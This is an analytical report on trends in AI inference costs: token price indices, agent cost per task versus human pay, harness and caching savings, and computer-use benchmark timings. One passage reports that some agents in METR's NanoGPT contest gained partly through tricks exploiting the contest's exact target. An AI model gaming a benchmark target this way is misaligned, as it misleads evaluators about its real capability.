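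Much of this fall probably came from using fewer tokens. Du gives o3's price as $10 per million input tokens. Luna's price of $0.20 is 50 times lower, which leaves a factor of about 15 for shorter reasoning and answers. The study probably used Luna's price after the July cut, because $0.0004 buys about 330 output tokens at the current price but would have bought fewer than 70 at the old one. Without that cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

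OpenAI gives a similar rate of decline for whole tasks. It says Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall in one year. OpenAI made this claim about its own product on the day it cut the price.

An earlier study by Epoch AI measured the price per token instead of the cost per question, and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found slower declines in *The Price of Progress*. For April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how fast the cost fell for models with equal scores, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems, the cost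 fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair that is closer to agents' work, the average was similar but very uncertain, because they had only 21 prices for 19 models. When they included all models, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of reaching a given score fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. At the same time, running the newest frontier models on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

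### Posted prices across the market

The cheapest-model studies track only the lowest prices on the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers more of it, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly collected from archived web pages. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability estimate for each of 782 models and calculated a matched-model index and a hedonic index for January 2025 to July 2026.

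The price of unchanged models fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same months, so all of the adjusted fall came from better models selling at similar prices. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index, which means it tracks the prices of unchanged products. On Zhu's main estimate, that method would miss 86% of the adjusted fall, measured in logarithms.

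The adjusted price fell in steps when new models arrived. February and September 2025 account for half of the total change, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The estimated change in its logarithm was +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

That flat stretch ends just as the cuts described above begin. Zhu left out August because that month's prices came from live web pages instead of the archive, and almost all the listings changed with the source. An earlier version of the paper included August and reported a faster fall, of 0.73 a year. In the November version, Zhu attributes the extra decline to the change of source, since the median price of the 203 models present in both months did not change.

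The results of the three studies remain far apart when expressed in the same unit:

| Measure | Period | Yearly fall, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: lowest cost per question at a given score | three years to 2026 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues: cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu: cheapest token from a model above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025 | January 2025 to July 2026 | 2.3 |
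| Zhu: cheapest token from a model above the median of January 2025 | same | 1.6 |
| Zhu: all posted prices, adjusted for capability | same | 1.7 |
| Zhu: unchanged models | same | 1.07 |

A likely reason for the gap is that Zhu measures the price per token, whereas the first two rows also count how many tokens a model needs. Epoch's researchers could choose the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit, so their figures include savings that do not appear on a price list. The choice between tracking the cheapest model and the whole market does not explain the gap, because even Zhu's cheapest-model figures are far below Epoch's.

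Zhu's main index also weights every listing equally, whether or not anyone uses it. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, Zhu estimated a different hedonic index for 2025. It fell by a factor of about 7 a year without weights and about 21 when more heavily used models got more weight. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that prices fell faster for the models people used more.

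An index of the price per completed task would be a better test of Epoch's result. Zhu tried to build one by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. The index rose by 0.31 a year in one version, rose by 0.79 in another and fell by 0.48 in a third. Every interval included zero, so it is unclear whether the price per task rose or fell.

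They also can't contradict Epoch's result. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each count to all the earlier months. Two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count, so the index doesn't capture changes in a model's token use over its life. It also covers only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost in Epoch's data, so it leaves out most of the models behind the 13-fold fall.

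### What businesses pay per token

Two companies publish indices based on what customers buy. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports both for October 2026. Silicon Data's index weights prices by volume, so it falls when customers move to cheaper models. It had dropped below $1 per million tokens, 54% under its peak of $2.07 in late May. Ramp, which manages companies' spending, bases its index on what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. That index had fallen 48% from its peak of $1.22 in late February.

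People at these companies and at OpenRouter give Phillips three reasons for the fall: customers are moving to cheaper models (including open-weight ones), the laboratories have cut their prices, and agents' long sessions consist largely of cached tokens. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so purchases of open-weight models from other companies can't lower it directly. Its fall has to come from price cuts, caching and a shift to the two companies' cheaper models.

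Caching makes the average price per token a poor guide to the cost of using agents. In the 30-step example, Opus 5.5 processes and writes 823,500 tokens for $0.47, an average of $0.57 per million. An 85-step task would use 5.8 million tokens and cost $2.00, an average of $0.34 per million. If a firm moved all its agents from the shorter task to the longer one, its average price per token would fall by 40% while its bill per task more than quadrupled.

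These averages can therefore fall without any change in list prices, and private discounts can lower them too. Zhu's index excludes discounts and the lower rate for cached input. A flat capability-adjusted index in the first half of 2026 is consistent with a fall in the prices buyers paid, especially since much of the fall in the two spending indices may have come after the July cuts.

### Are the low prices subsidised?

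Investors have put large sums into AI companies, some of which may be selling below cost. Nils H. Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, objects that such subsidies may explain part of the fall in price. He suggests adding the companies' operating losses to the price, and expects that the decline would then be much less steep.

A constant subsidy lowers prices but doesn't make them fall faster, so a subsidy affects the trend only if it grows. Suppose a company sold at cost three years ago and now charges half its costs. At Epoch's rate, the price of a given score would have fallen 2,197-fold in that time. The company's costs would have fallen by half that factor, which is still more than tenfold a year. If costs had fallen only fivefold a year, a company that started by selling at cost would now have to charge about 6% of its costs.

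Shrinking profit margins would also make prices fall faster than costs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate this effect by looking at open-weight models, where competition between hosts keeps margins small. Prices of these models fell slightly more slowly than those of closed models, which suggests that competition accounts for part of the fall. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and distillation.

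The method has weaknesses, because a host can sell at a loss to win customers and its price doesn't have to cover the cost of developing the model. Du makes a similar argument from a single case. DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1, an earlier reasoning model. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than a high running cost, because otherwise no company could have offered reasoning profitably at $0.55. But this assumes DeepSeek made a profit at that price.

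Subsidies affect price comparisons more over a few months than over several years. In November, Gemini 4 Argon's effective price was half that of Claude Opus 5.5, and in December the two cost the same. Such offers particularly affect measures that track the cheapest model, because one temporary price can set the minimum for the whole market. A firm that plans to run agents for a year should use the price after the promotion ends.

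### Leaked benchmark questions

Benchmark questions and their answers can end up in the training data for new models. A cheap model may then reach an old score partly by remembering the answers, and the price of that score will fall faster than the price of real ability. Remembering an answer takes less reasoning than working it out, so leaked answers could also explain some of the saving in tokens.

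Zhu checked for signs of leaks in the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu compared models from different years that should have been equally able, to find benchmarks on which the newer ones did unexpectedly well or badly. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed such differences between model years. Leaks would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

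Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it made the estimated price fall much smaller. Zhu's main estimate of the annual fall dropped from 40% to 29%, with an interval that now included zero. An alternative estimate, which ignores the uncertainty in the capability scores, dropped from 59% to 32%. A hedonic index depends on the distances between the models' capability scores as well as on their order. Without the six benchmarks, a given difference in capability went with a much smaller difference in price, so the index made a smaller adjustment for the improvement in models over the period.

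This result doesn't carry over directly to Epoch's study, which measures only whether a model reaches a given score, not the distances between models. A leak would affect Epoch's figure by letting a cheap model reach that score too early. The game puzzles offer a rough check, because developers probably have less reason to train their models on chess problems than on mathematics and science. The cost of a given score on those puzzles still fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year. That is slower than on mathematics, which is consistent with leaks playing some part, but much too fast for leaks in the other subjects to explain the whole decline.

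## The cost of a completed task

The cost of a task can rise even while token prices fall. Zhu's index of the price per task was too uncertain to show whether that price has risen or fallen. Other researchers have studied what agents spend on whole tasks, and some have compared it with what a person would charge.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their ability by time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Length means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. The longest horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether the cost of reaching them was growing too.

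Ord could not calculate agents' hourly costs from METR's headline results, because METR keeps spending until a model stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord instead used a METR chart of each model's time horizon at different budgets per task. If a budget of *B* dollars gives a horizon of *h* hours, the hourly cost is *B*/*h*. An agent that needs a $20 budget for a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

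Ord calls the budget with the lowest hourly cost the model's sweet spot. At that budget, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%. At smaller budgets, spending 1% more lengthens it by more than 1%, and at larger budgets by less. Ord places the start of the final plateau where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

A human engineer on the chart cost at least $120 an hour. Grok 4, from xAI, cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot but $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so the budget per task had to rise about 25-fold, from $10 to $240, to make the horizon 2.7 times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these 2025 figures are not a guide to current costs.

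Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was growing exponentially. If so, agents would become worth using for a task only some time after METR's trend shows they can first do it. Ord acknowledged that the analysis covered few models, fitted no trend line and did not plot costs against release dates. METR had also apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the older o1, so their true costs might be several times lower. The apparent rise depends largely on two of these models, o3 and GPT-5.

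### Cost as a share of human pay

One reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, it takes successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's time horizon and divides the token cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. The median ratio is roughly 3% for recent frontier models. The median did not rise from one frontier model to the next, even as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

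The two results differ because Ord's budget is a limit on spending, whereas the run records estimate what each agent spent. On the chart, a run that does not finish within the budget counts as a failure, so a model's horizon depends partly on whether the budget is large enough for tasks much longer than that horizon. In GPT-5's case, Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Reaching a horizon of one to two hours on the chart takes a budget of more than $10, but GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29.

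The run records are better evidence of what a typical success costs, but they are biased too, because agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed runs raises the median cost for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but produces no upward trend. The costs are rough because the records give only each run's total tokens, not the split between input and output.

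Progress in the same records is almost as fast with a spending limit as without one. Under the limit, a task counts as done only if the agent succeeds and spends less than a set fraction of what a human would be paid for it. With limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of that pay, the longest task that agents could complete in half of their attempts still doubled in length about every three months.

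A completed task can cost much more than the tokens for one attempt, because failed attempts and checking also cost money. Suppose an engineer would charge $120 for a one-hour task, and the tokens for each attempt cost 3% of that, or $3.60. If half the attempts succeed, failures cost as much as successes, and an engineer spends ten minutes checking each attempt, the formula in the first section gives a cost of about $47 per completed task. This is 39% of the engineer's price, and $40 of it is for checking.

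Another reply to Ord distinguishes two reasons why the cost per task rises. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does a four-hour task for $20. The cost per task has quadrupled, but so has the cost of hiring a person, so the agent is still just as good a bargain. If the successor instead needed $50 for the one-hour task, its cost would have risen from 4% of human pay to 42%, and another such increase would make it more expensive than a person. Only this second kind of rise threatens the use of agents. The argument depends on an agent's costs growing roughly in line with the length of the task. This is plausible for tasks with clear goals, but less so when the agent must first find out what its user wants and may spend money on many wrong approaches.

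In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain argues that a new ability can be expensive at first but does not stay expensive. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Denain estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, somewhat less than the factor of 13 that Epoch AI measured later. He warns that the decline may slow because very small models may never make good agents. He also warns that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

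Ord and the analysis of run records both try to measure the hourly cost of the best agents, and they contradict each other because only one finds a rise. Denain looks at how long a high cost lasts. Ord also expects costs to fall after a model first reaches a given horizon, so Ord and Denain disagree about how long that takes. If an agent can do a task but costs ten times too much, Denain's rates imply that it will be cheap enough in 12 to 17 months.

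### Paying for improvement in the NanoGPT contest

These comparisons all cover tasks that an agent either completes or fails. METR (2026) also compared costs on open-ended work, where more spending may always improve the result. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026.

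To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants about six of their improvements. These had taken around 140 hours and together saved 9.8%, which works out to about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. After correcting these estimates upwards to match the interviews, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

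METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and chip rental, and let them work alone for up to five days. They started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the amount of spending at which an agent and a person would have achieved the same gain. The agent is the better buy only below that amount.

After METR repeated the measurements to remove the effects of chance, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four, sped up training by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1%. If they used the whole budget, each 1% cost about $6,700 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $10,000 with GPT-5.5, well above the human price.

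Restarting the agent might not bring another 1.5%. METR suggests that agents find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run would mostly repeat the same search. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, most of which made small changes to a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks that depended on the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target.

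The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own figures show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because contestants also drew on published research and many hours of conversation. That would make the agents look worse than they are. Chip rental would have the same effect, because it made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs but METR left it out of the human estimate. The agents had 32 chips available throughout and probably used them wastefully. METR doubts that thriftier agents would have achieved larger gains, because the agents' progress had largely levelled off.

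The main reason not to apply these results to the present is that METR tested older models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the laboratories have released several stronger models since. But if tokens are only 10% to 30% of the cost of such work, lower token prices alone would save little.

### Same task, different bill

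METR's comparison used one long run per model, but an agent's costs vary from one run to the next. Bai and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 software repairs described in the first section. For a given model and repair, the most expensive of four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same repair.

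The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already worked on, which suggests that they were repeating work without making progress rather than being more careful. A spending limit might therefore stop many unproductive runs and few that would have succeeded.

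It's hard to know where to set the limit, because people and agents both predict costs poorly. Experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need for each repair were only weakly related to the agents' token use. Of the repairs expected to take over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average repair expected to take under 15 minutes. Bai and colleagues also let the agents inspect the code and forecast their own token use. The correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model's forecasts were too low. Forecasting cost more than twice as much as the repair itself for Claude Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

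Some models also stop sooner than others when they can't complete a task. On the repairs that every model failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens than on those that every model completed. Kimi K2 used about two million more. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which failed attempts used, on average, four times the resources of successful ones. At that ratio, the failed attempt in the $47 task above would use $14.40 in tokens instead of $3.60, raising the total cost to $58.

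### Changing the software around the model

A firm can change an agent's costs without changing its model. Park and colleagues ran 100 software tasks with the same models in different harnesses and found that the cost differed by up to a factor of 2.6. A minimal harness, with no standing instructions and little more than a command line, solved about as many tasks as Claude Code and Codex, which often cost twice as much. Many of the extra instructions in the commercial products concern the user's experience, such as how to present results on screen. These may be worth paying for when a person is watching, but they add little to the agent's chance of success on these tasks.

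Agents also carry a lot of useless text. In the runs that Park and colleagues examined, the agents later referred to only 27% of what their tools had returned, yet they paid to reread all of it at every step. Deleting the rest seems an obvious saving, but it breaks the cache for all the text that follows. If a deletion removes Δ tokens, leaves *L* tokens to write back into the cache and has *N* steps still to run, the saving is

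*N* × Δ × price of cached input − *L* × price of a cache write − cost of any extra steps

Suppose the agent in the 30-step example continues past step 30, and the harness deletes 20,000 of the 49,000 tokens in its history. At the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, writing back the other 29,000 costs 14.5 cents, while each later step saves 0.4 cents. The deletion pays for itself only after about 36 more steps, or later if the agent has to look up something the harness deleted. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which removing 38% of the tokens from tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what it had lost.

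Park and colleagues shortened tools' output before it entered the history, and deleted older text only when they expected the saving to exceed the cost. They also gave agents an index of the files. Together with other changes, this cut costs by 23% on average and the success rate by 3%, so a completed task cost about 21% less. The savings were largest on long runs, reaching 33% on those above a million tokens, but between 17% and 29% of tasks became more expensive. Asking the small GPT-6 Luna model to combine several tool calls in one step, without the other changes, raised the cost by 2%. The model took 19% fewer steps but made unnecessary calls.

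In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) report larger savings at Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. They ran 22 office tasks on six models, first with Writer's old harness and then with its new one. The average cost per task fell from $0.21 to $0.12, and the median time fell from 48 seconds to 27. Every model became at least a third cheaper. For comparison, switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest in the old harness would have saved 36%. The completion score rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but that change is too small to mean much with 22 tasks.

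The cost of the most expensive task, a research report that took several steps, fell by 46%, but its score also fell from 0.80 to 0.60, a loss that isn't visible in the averages. If the score is taken as a success rate, the cost per completed report fell by only 28%. The smaller models also did worse with the new harness on some kinds of work, particularly when they had to use outside tools.

Ali and colleagues work for the company Writer, and they ran the old harness only once. Their dollar figures are also hard to reconcile with their description of it. The old harness sent about 49 kilobytes of instructions, or some 12,000 tokens, with every call. The average of 14,200 tokens per task would therefore cover little more than one call, yet they describe a typical task as taking a dozen or more. They also price all input at the full rate, so the reported saving does not include the new harness's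 better use of caching. Park and colleagues' tests are stronger evidence for the general finding that the harness can double the cost of the same work.

### Cost per task of the newest models

Artificial Analysis regularly publishes the cost of running new models on its Intelligence Index. Since version 5 came out in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the index has given equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task as a weighted average over nine tests, counting every task attempted, whether or not the model succeeds. The table gives costs for Anthropic's models at the maximum reasoning setting, though the version 5 figure for Fable 5.1 may use a different one.

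| Model | Index as of early September 2026 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.34 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.14 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.76 | $10.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | $26.54 |

The two columns come from different versions of the test, so their costs are not comparable. Fable 5.1 cost almost three times as much per task on the new version, probably because the new tasks take more work. The difference between Fable 5's $3.14 and Fable 5.2's $26.54 therefore doesn't measure a change in the models alone.

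Within each column, Anthropic's newest Fable model cost more than the one before. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Without the cut in the price of cached input, a task would have cost $5.16 instead of $3.76. Fable 5.2 then cost 2.4 times as much per task as Fable 5.1, and a task took 44 minutes on average. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a 20% cost reduction, but this applies only to the price per token. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 275 million output tokens for the whole index, against 110 million in its *Claude Fable 5.1*.

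Customers get a better model for the money, since the score rose from 50 to 65. But if the score is treated as a rough success rate, the cost per completed task still nearly doubled, from about $22 to $41. However, these figures are averages over the whole index, and Fable 5.2 presumably completed tasks that Fable 5.1 could not do at any price.

These models are also expensive to run at their maximum setting. Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its score on the September index rose from 58 to 66. One setting below the maximum, it scored 65 at $2.72 per task, so the last point added $1.04 per task. METR (2026) argues that a score is enough by itself when it hardly depends on spending, but that a measure of ability must account for spending when more money greatly improves results.

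The cost of reaching a given score fell quickly over the same months. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) found that Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at a 26% lower cost per task, about six weeks after Fable 5 came out. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices at the time, and Astra's cached input was four times as expensive, so the saving must have come from using fewer tokens.

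The same pattern holds for long assignments, at higher prices. The Decoder reports that tasks in a test of extended knowledge work cost an average of $22.30 with Fable 5 and $17.79 with Opus 5 at its maximum setting. Two settings lower, Opus 5 averaged $10.41 per task and still received better ratings than Fable 5.

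## Timed tests of agents that operate a computer

Speed matters especially for computer-use agents, because the user may be unable to use the computer while the agent controls the mouse and keyboard. Most timed tests of these agents use OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks from 2024, or its much longer successor, OSWorld 2.0.

### What an OSWorld task contains

Each OSWorld task gives an agent a computer in a prepared state and an instruction in plain language, such as to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome or to double the line spacing of two paragraphs. When the agent stops or reaches its step limit, a program checks the state of the computer. Under the original rules, the agent either passes or fails. People passed 72.4% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds per task.

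At each step, the model receives a new screenshot and replies with an operation, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. Some agents put several operations into one step. Others make several model calls per step, for instance one to plan, one to find the coordinates of a button and one to check the outcome.

### The position in 2025

*OSWORLD-HUMAN* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two leading open-source agents of 2025 on 39 of the tasks. Agent S2 used GPT-4.1 to plan each step and then to check from a new screenshot whether the action had worked ("reflection"). GTA1 used o3 to propose several actions in parallel and then to choose one ("judging"). Both agents used a small model to find screen coordinates.

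| Share of task time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53% | 75% |
| Reflection or judging | 34% | 23% |
| Finding coordinates | 4% | 2% |
| Looking up similar tasks | 3% | none |
| Taking screenshots and carrying out actions | 3% | 1% |

Calls to large models took up nearly all of the agents' time. A step typically lasted 20 to 30 seconds, according to Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang's conference slides for *OSWorld-Human*. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds.

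Late steps took up to three times as long as early ones because each prompt contained the screenshots, plans and comments from all earlier steps. The slides give a median of 10,000 to 15,000 uncached tokens per prompt, so the models spent most of each call processing the prompt. Caching should remove much of this slowdown.

Abhyankar and colleagues report an average cost of $2.43 per task for GTA1, but the token counts and prices they list for the 39 tasks add up to $307, or $7.87 per task. Some of that money was spent on loops. In the Bing task, the planning model repeatedly called for a click in the list of search engines, but the small model kept returning coordinates near the browser's tabs. One such loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. In failed attempts of more than 50 steps, 66% of the steps were in loops.

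To find out how many steps the tasks need, two graduate students wrote down the shortest path they could find for each of the 369 tasks and tested it. Abhyankar and colleagues then scored the published runs of 16 agents against these paths:

efficiency score = average of (human steps ÷ agent's steps, or 0 for a failed task) × (1 − average steps in failed tasks ÷ step limit)

The best agent, a version of Agent S2 that used Gemini 2.5, passed 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6% for efficiency. The efficiency score fell to 9.6% when the human path could combine several operations in one step. The finding that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary comes from dividing 41.4 by these two scores.

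The score behind that ratio also falls when failed attempts run long, so the ratio is not a direct count of steps. If Agent S2's failures averaged 20 of its 50 allowed steps, its successful runs would have taken roughly 1.6 times as many steps as the human path, or 2.6 times with combined operations. The agents took more steps than necessary, but perhaps not as many as the headline figure suggests.

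### A common clock

Timings from different laboratories are hard to compare because the machines and harnesses differ. For *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran every agent on the same virtual machines at one cloud provider, with the same screen resolution. They timed each agent from when it received the instruction until it finished or reached a limit, excluding the time spent preparing the computer and checking the result.

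They also tested whether clicks and keystrokes arrived as sent. Some widely used tools typed ">" when the agent had sent "<", and a harness for Google's Gemini models scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down. They corrected these errors, which would otherwise have added steps that were not due to the model.

Results published in September 2026 cover 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on 50 OSWorld tasks. The tasks were chosen to preserve the scores and ranking of earlier agents, but the sample is less reliable for speed. In a check against the full set, average times were off by 31 seconds.

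A configuration is on the joint frontier if no other one matches or beats it on score, time and cost together. By the figures that Aggarwal and colleagues list, eight configurations qualify:

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
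| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 81.6% | 161 s | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 75.6% | 119 s | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 65.8% | 100 s | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 |

The scores include partial credit, and one task is worth two points, so the top four are within two tasks of each other. Astra at its highest setting is on the frontier only because it was 0.3 seconds faster than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it cost more than six times as much. The 0.3-second difference means little, since Astra's average time at the low setting varied by about two seconds between repeated runs. No open-weight model reached the frontier. Kimi K3 at its maximum setting matched Astra's score at high effort but took 4.4 times as long.

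### How speed has changed

Agents now take much less time per step than they did in 2025. Opus 5 made 16 model calls in its 86 seconds, or one every 5.3 seconds including the desktop's response, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made one every 7 seconds. The 2025 agents needed 20 to 30 seconds per step, partly because they called large models more than once per step. The fastest high-scoring agents now take about as long as a person does on these short tasks, although the agents' 90-second average on 50 tasks isn't strictly comparable with the human median of 112 seconds on all 369.

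Models from one company on identical machines give a cleaner comparison. At medium effort, the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 57.6%, taking 268 seconds and costing $0.59 per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort took less than half the time, cost less than a fifth as much and scored 34 points higher. At the highest setting, Meta's Muse Spark models became cheaper but slower. Between versions 1.1 and 1.3, the cost per task fell from $1.69 to $0.16, while the time rose from 417 to 612 seconds and the score fell by two points.

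Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the fast agents finish sooner because they write fewer tokens, not because they write them more quickly. Opus 5 wrote about 1,800 tokens per task. Writing them at its standard speed takes 34 of the 86 seconds, so fast mode would save only about 20 seconds. Waiting for the desktop probably takes about another 30 seconds, because the standard set-up pauses for two seconds after every step to let the software respond.

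Removing that wait made tasks slower and more expensive in one test. Aggarwal and colleagues built a connection that returns a screenshot within 30 milliseconds of an action and tried it with Astra at low effort. The desktop's own processing time fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the whole task took 99 seconds instead of 90 and cost $0.91 instead of $0.53, because the screenshots arrived before the software had reacted. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, Astra received an image without the window and took 5.8 seconds to request another. A wait of a tenth of a second would have been enough, but current models don't choose their waits that well.

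Less reasoning can also slow an agent down. Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated 1,600 tokens per task at low reasoning effort and 4,100 at medium, but it took 492 seconds at low effort and 268 at medium. At low effort it kept repeating actions that had failed, and needed 56 calls instead of 33. On the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, medium effort doubled the time and cost on OSWorld without raising the score.

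Here too, almost all failures were on the same tasks, so repeating failed tasks would gain almost nothing. In five runs of the 50 tasks, Astra at low effort fully completed an average of 87.2% per run. It fully completed 44 tasks (88.0%) at least once and never completed the other six.

### Tasks that take people hours

OSWorld's tasks are now too easy to separate the best agents. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the company's guide, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, find an employee's details in an old report and respond to a message that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when limited to one call per step.

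A program checks an average of 27 points per task. An agent completes a task only if it satisfies all of them, and its partial score measures how much of the task it got right. The table shows results for some mid-2026 models at their highest reasoning settings, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Output tokens | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
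|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 | $25.50 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 71,000 | $2.40 | $52 |

GPT-5.5 used about 3,000 output tokens for each percentage point of tasks it completed. The two Opus models scored higher, but used roughly 20,000 to 30,000 more output tokens for each additional point. This comparison between models doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would score with more tokens. Its score barely changed when XLANG Lab raised the limit from 150 steps to 500.

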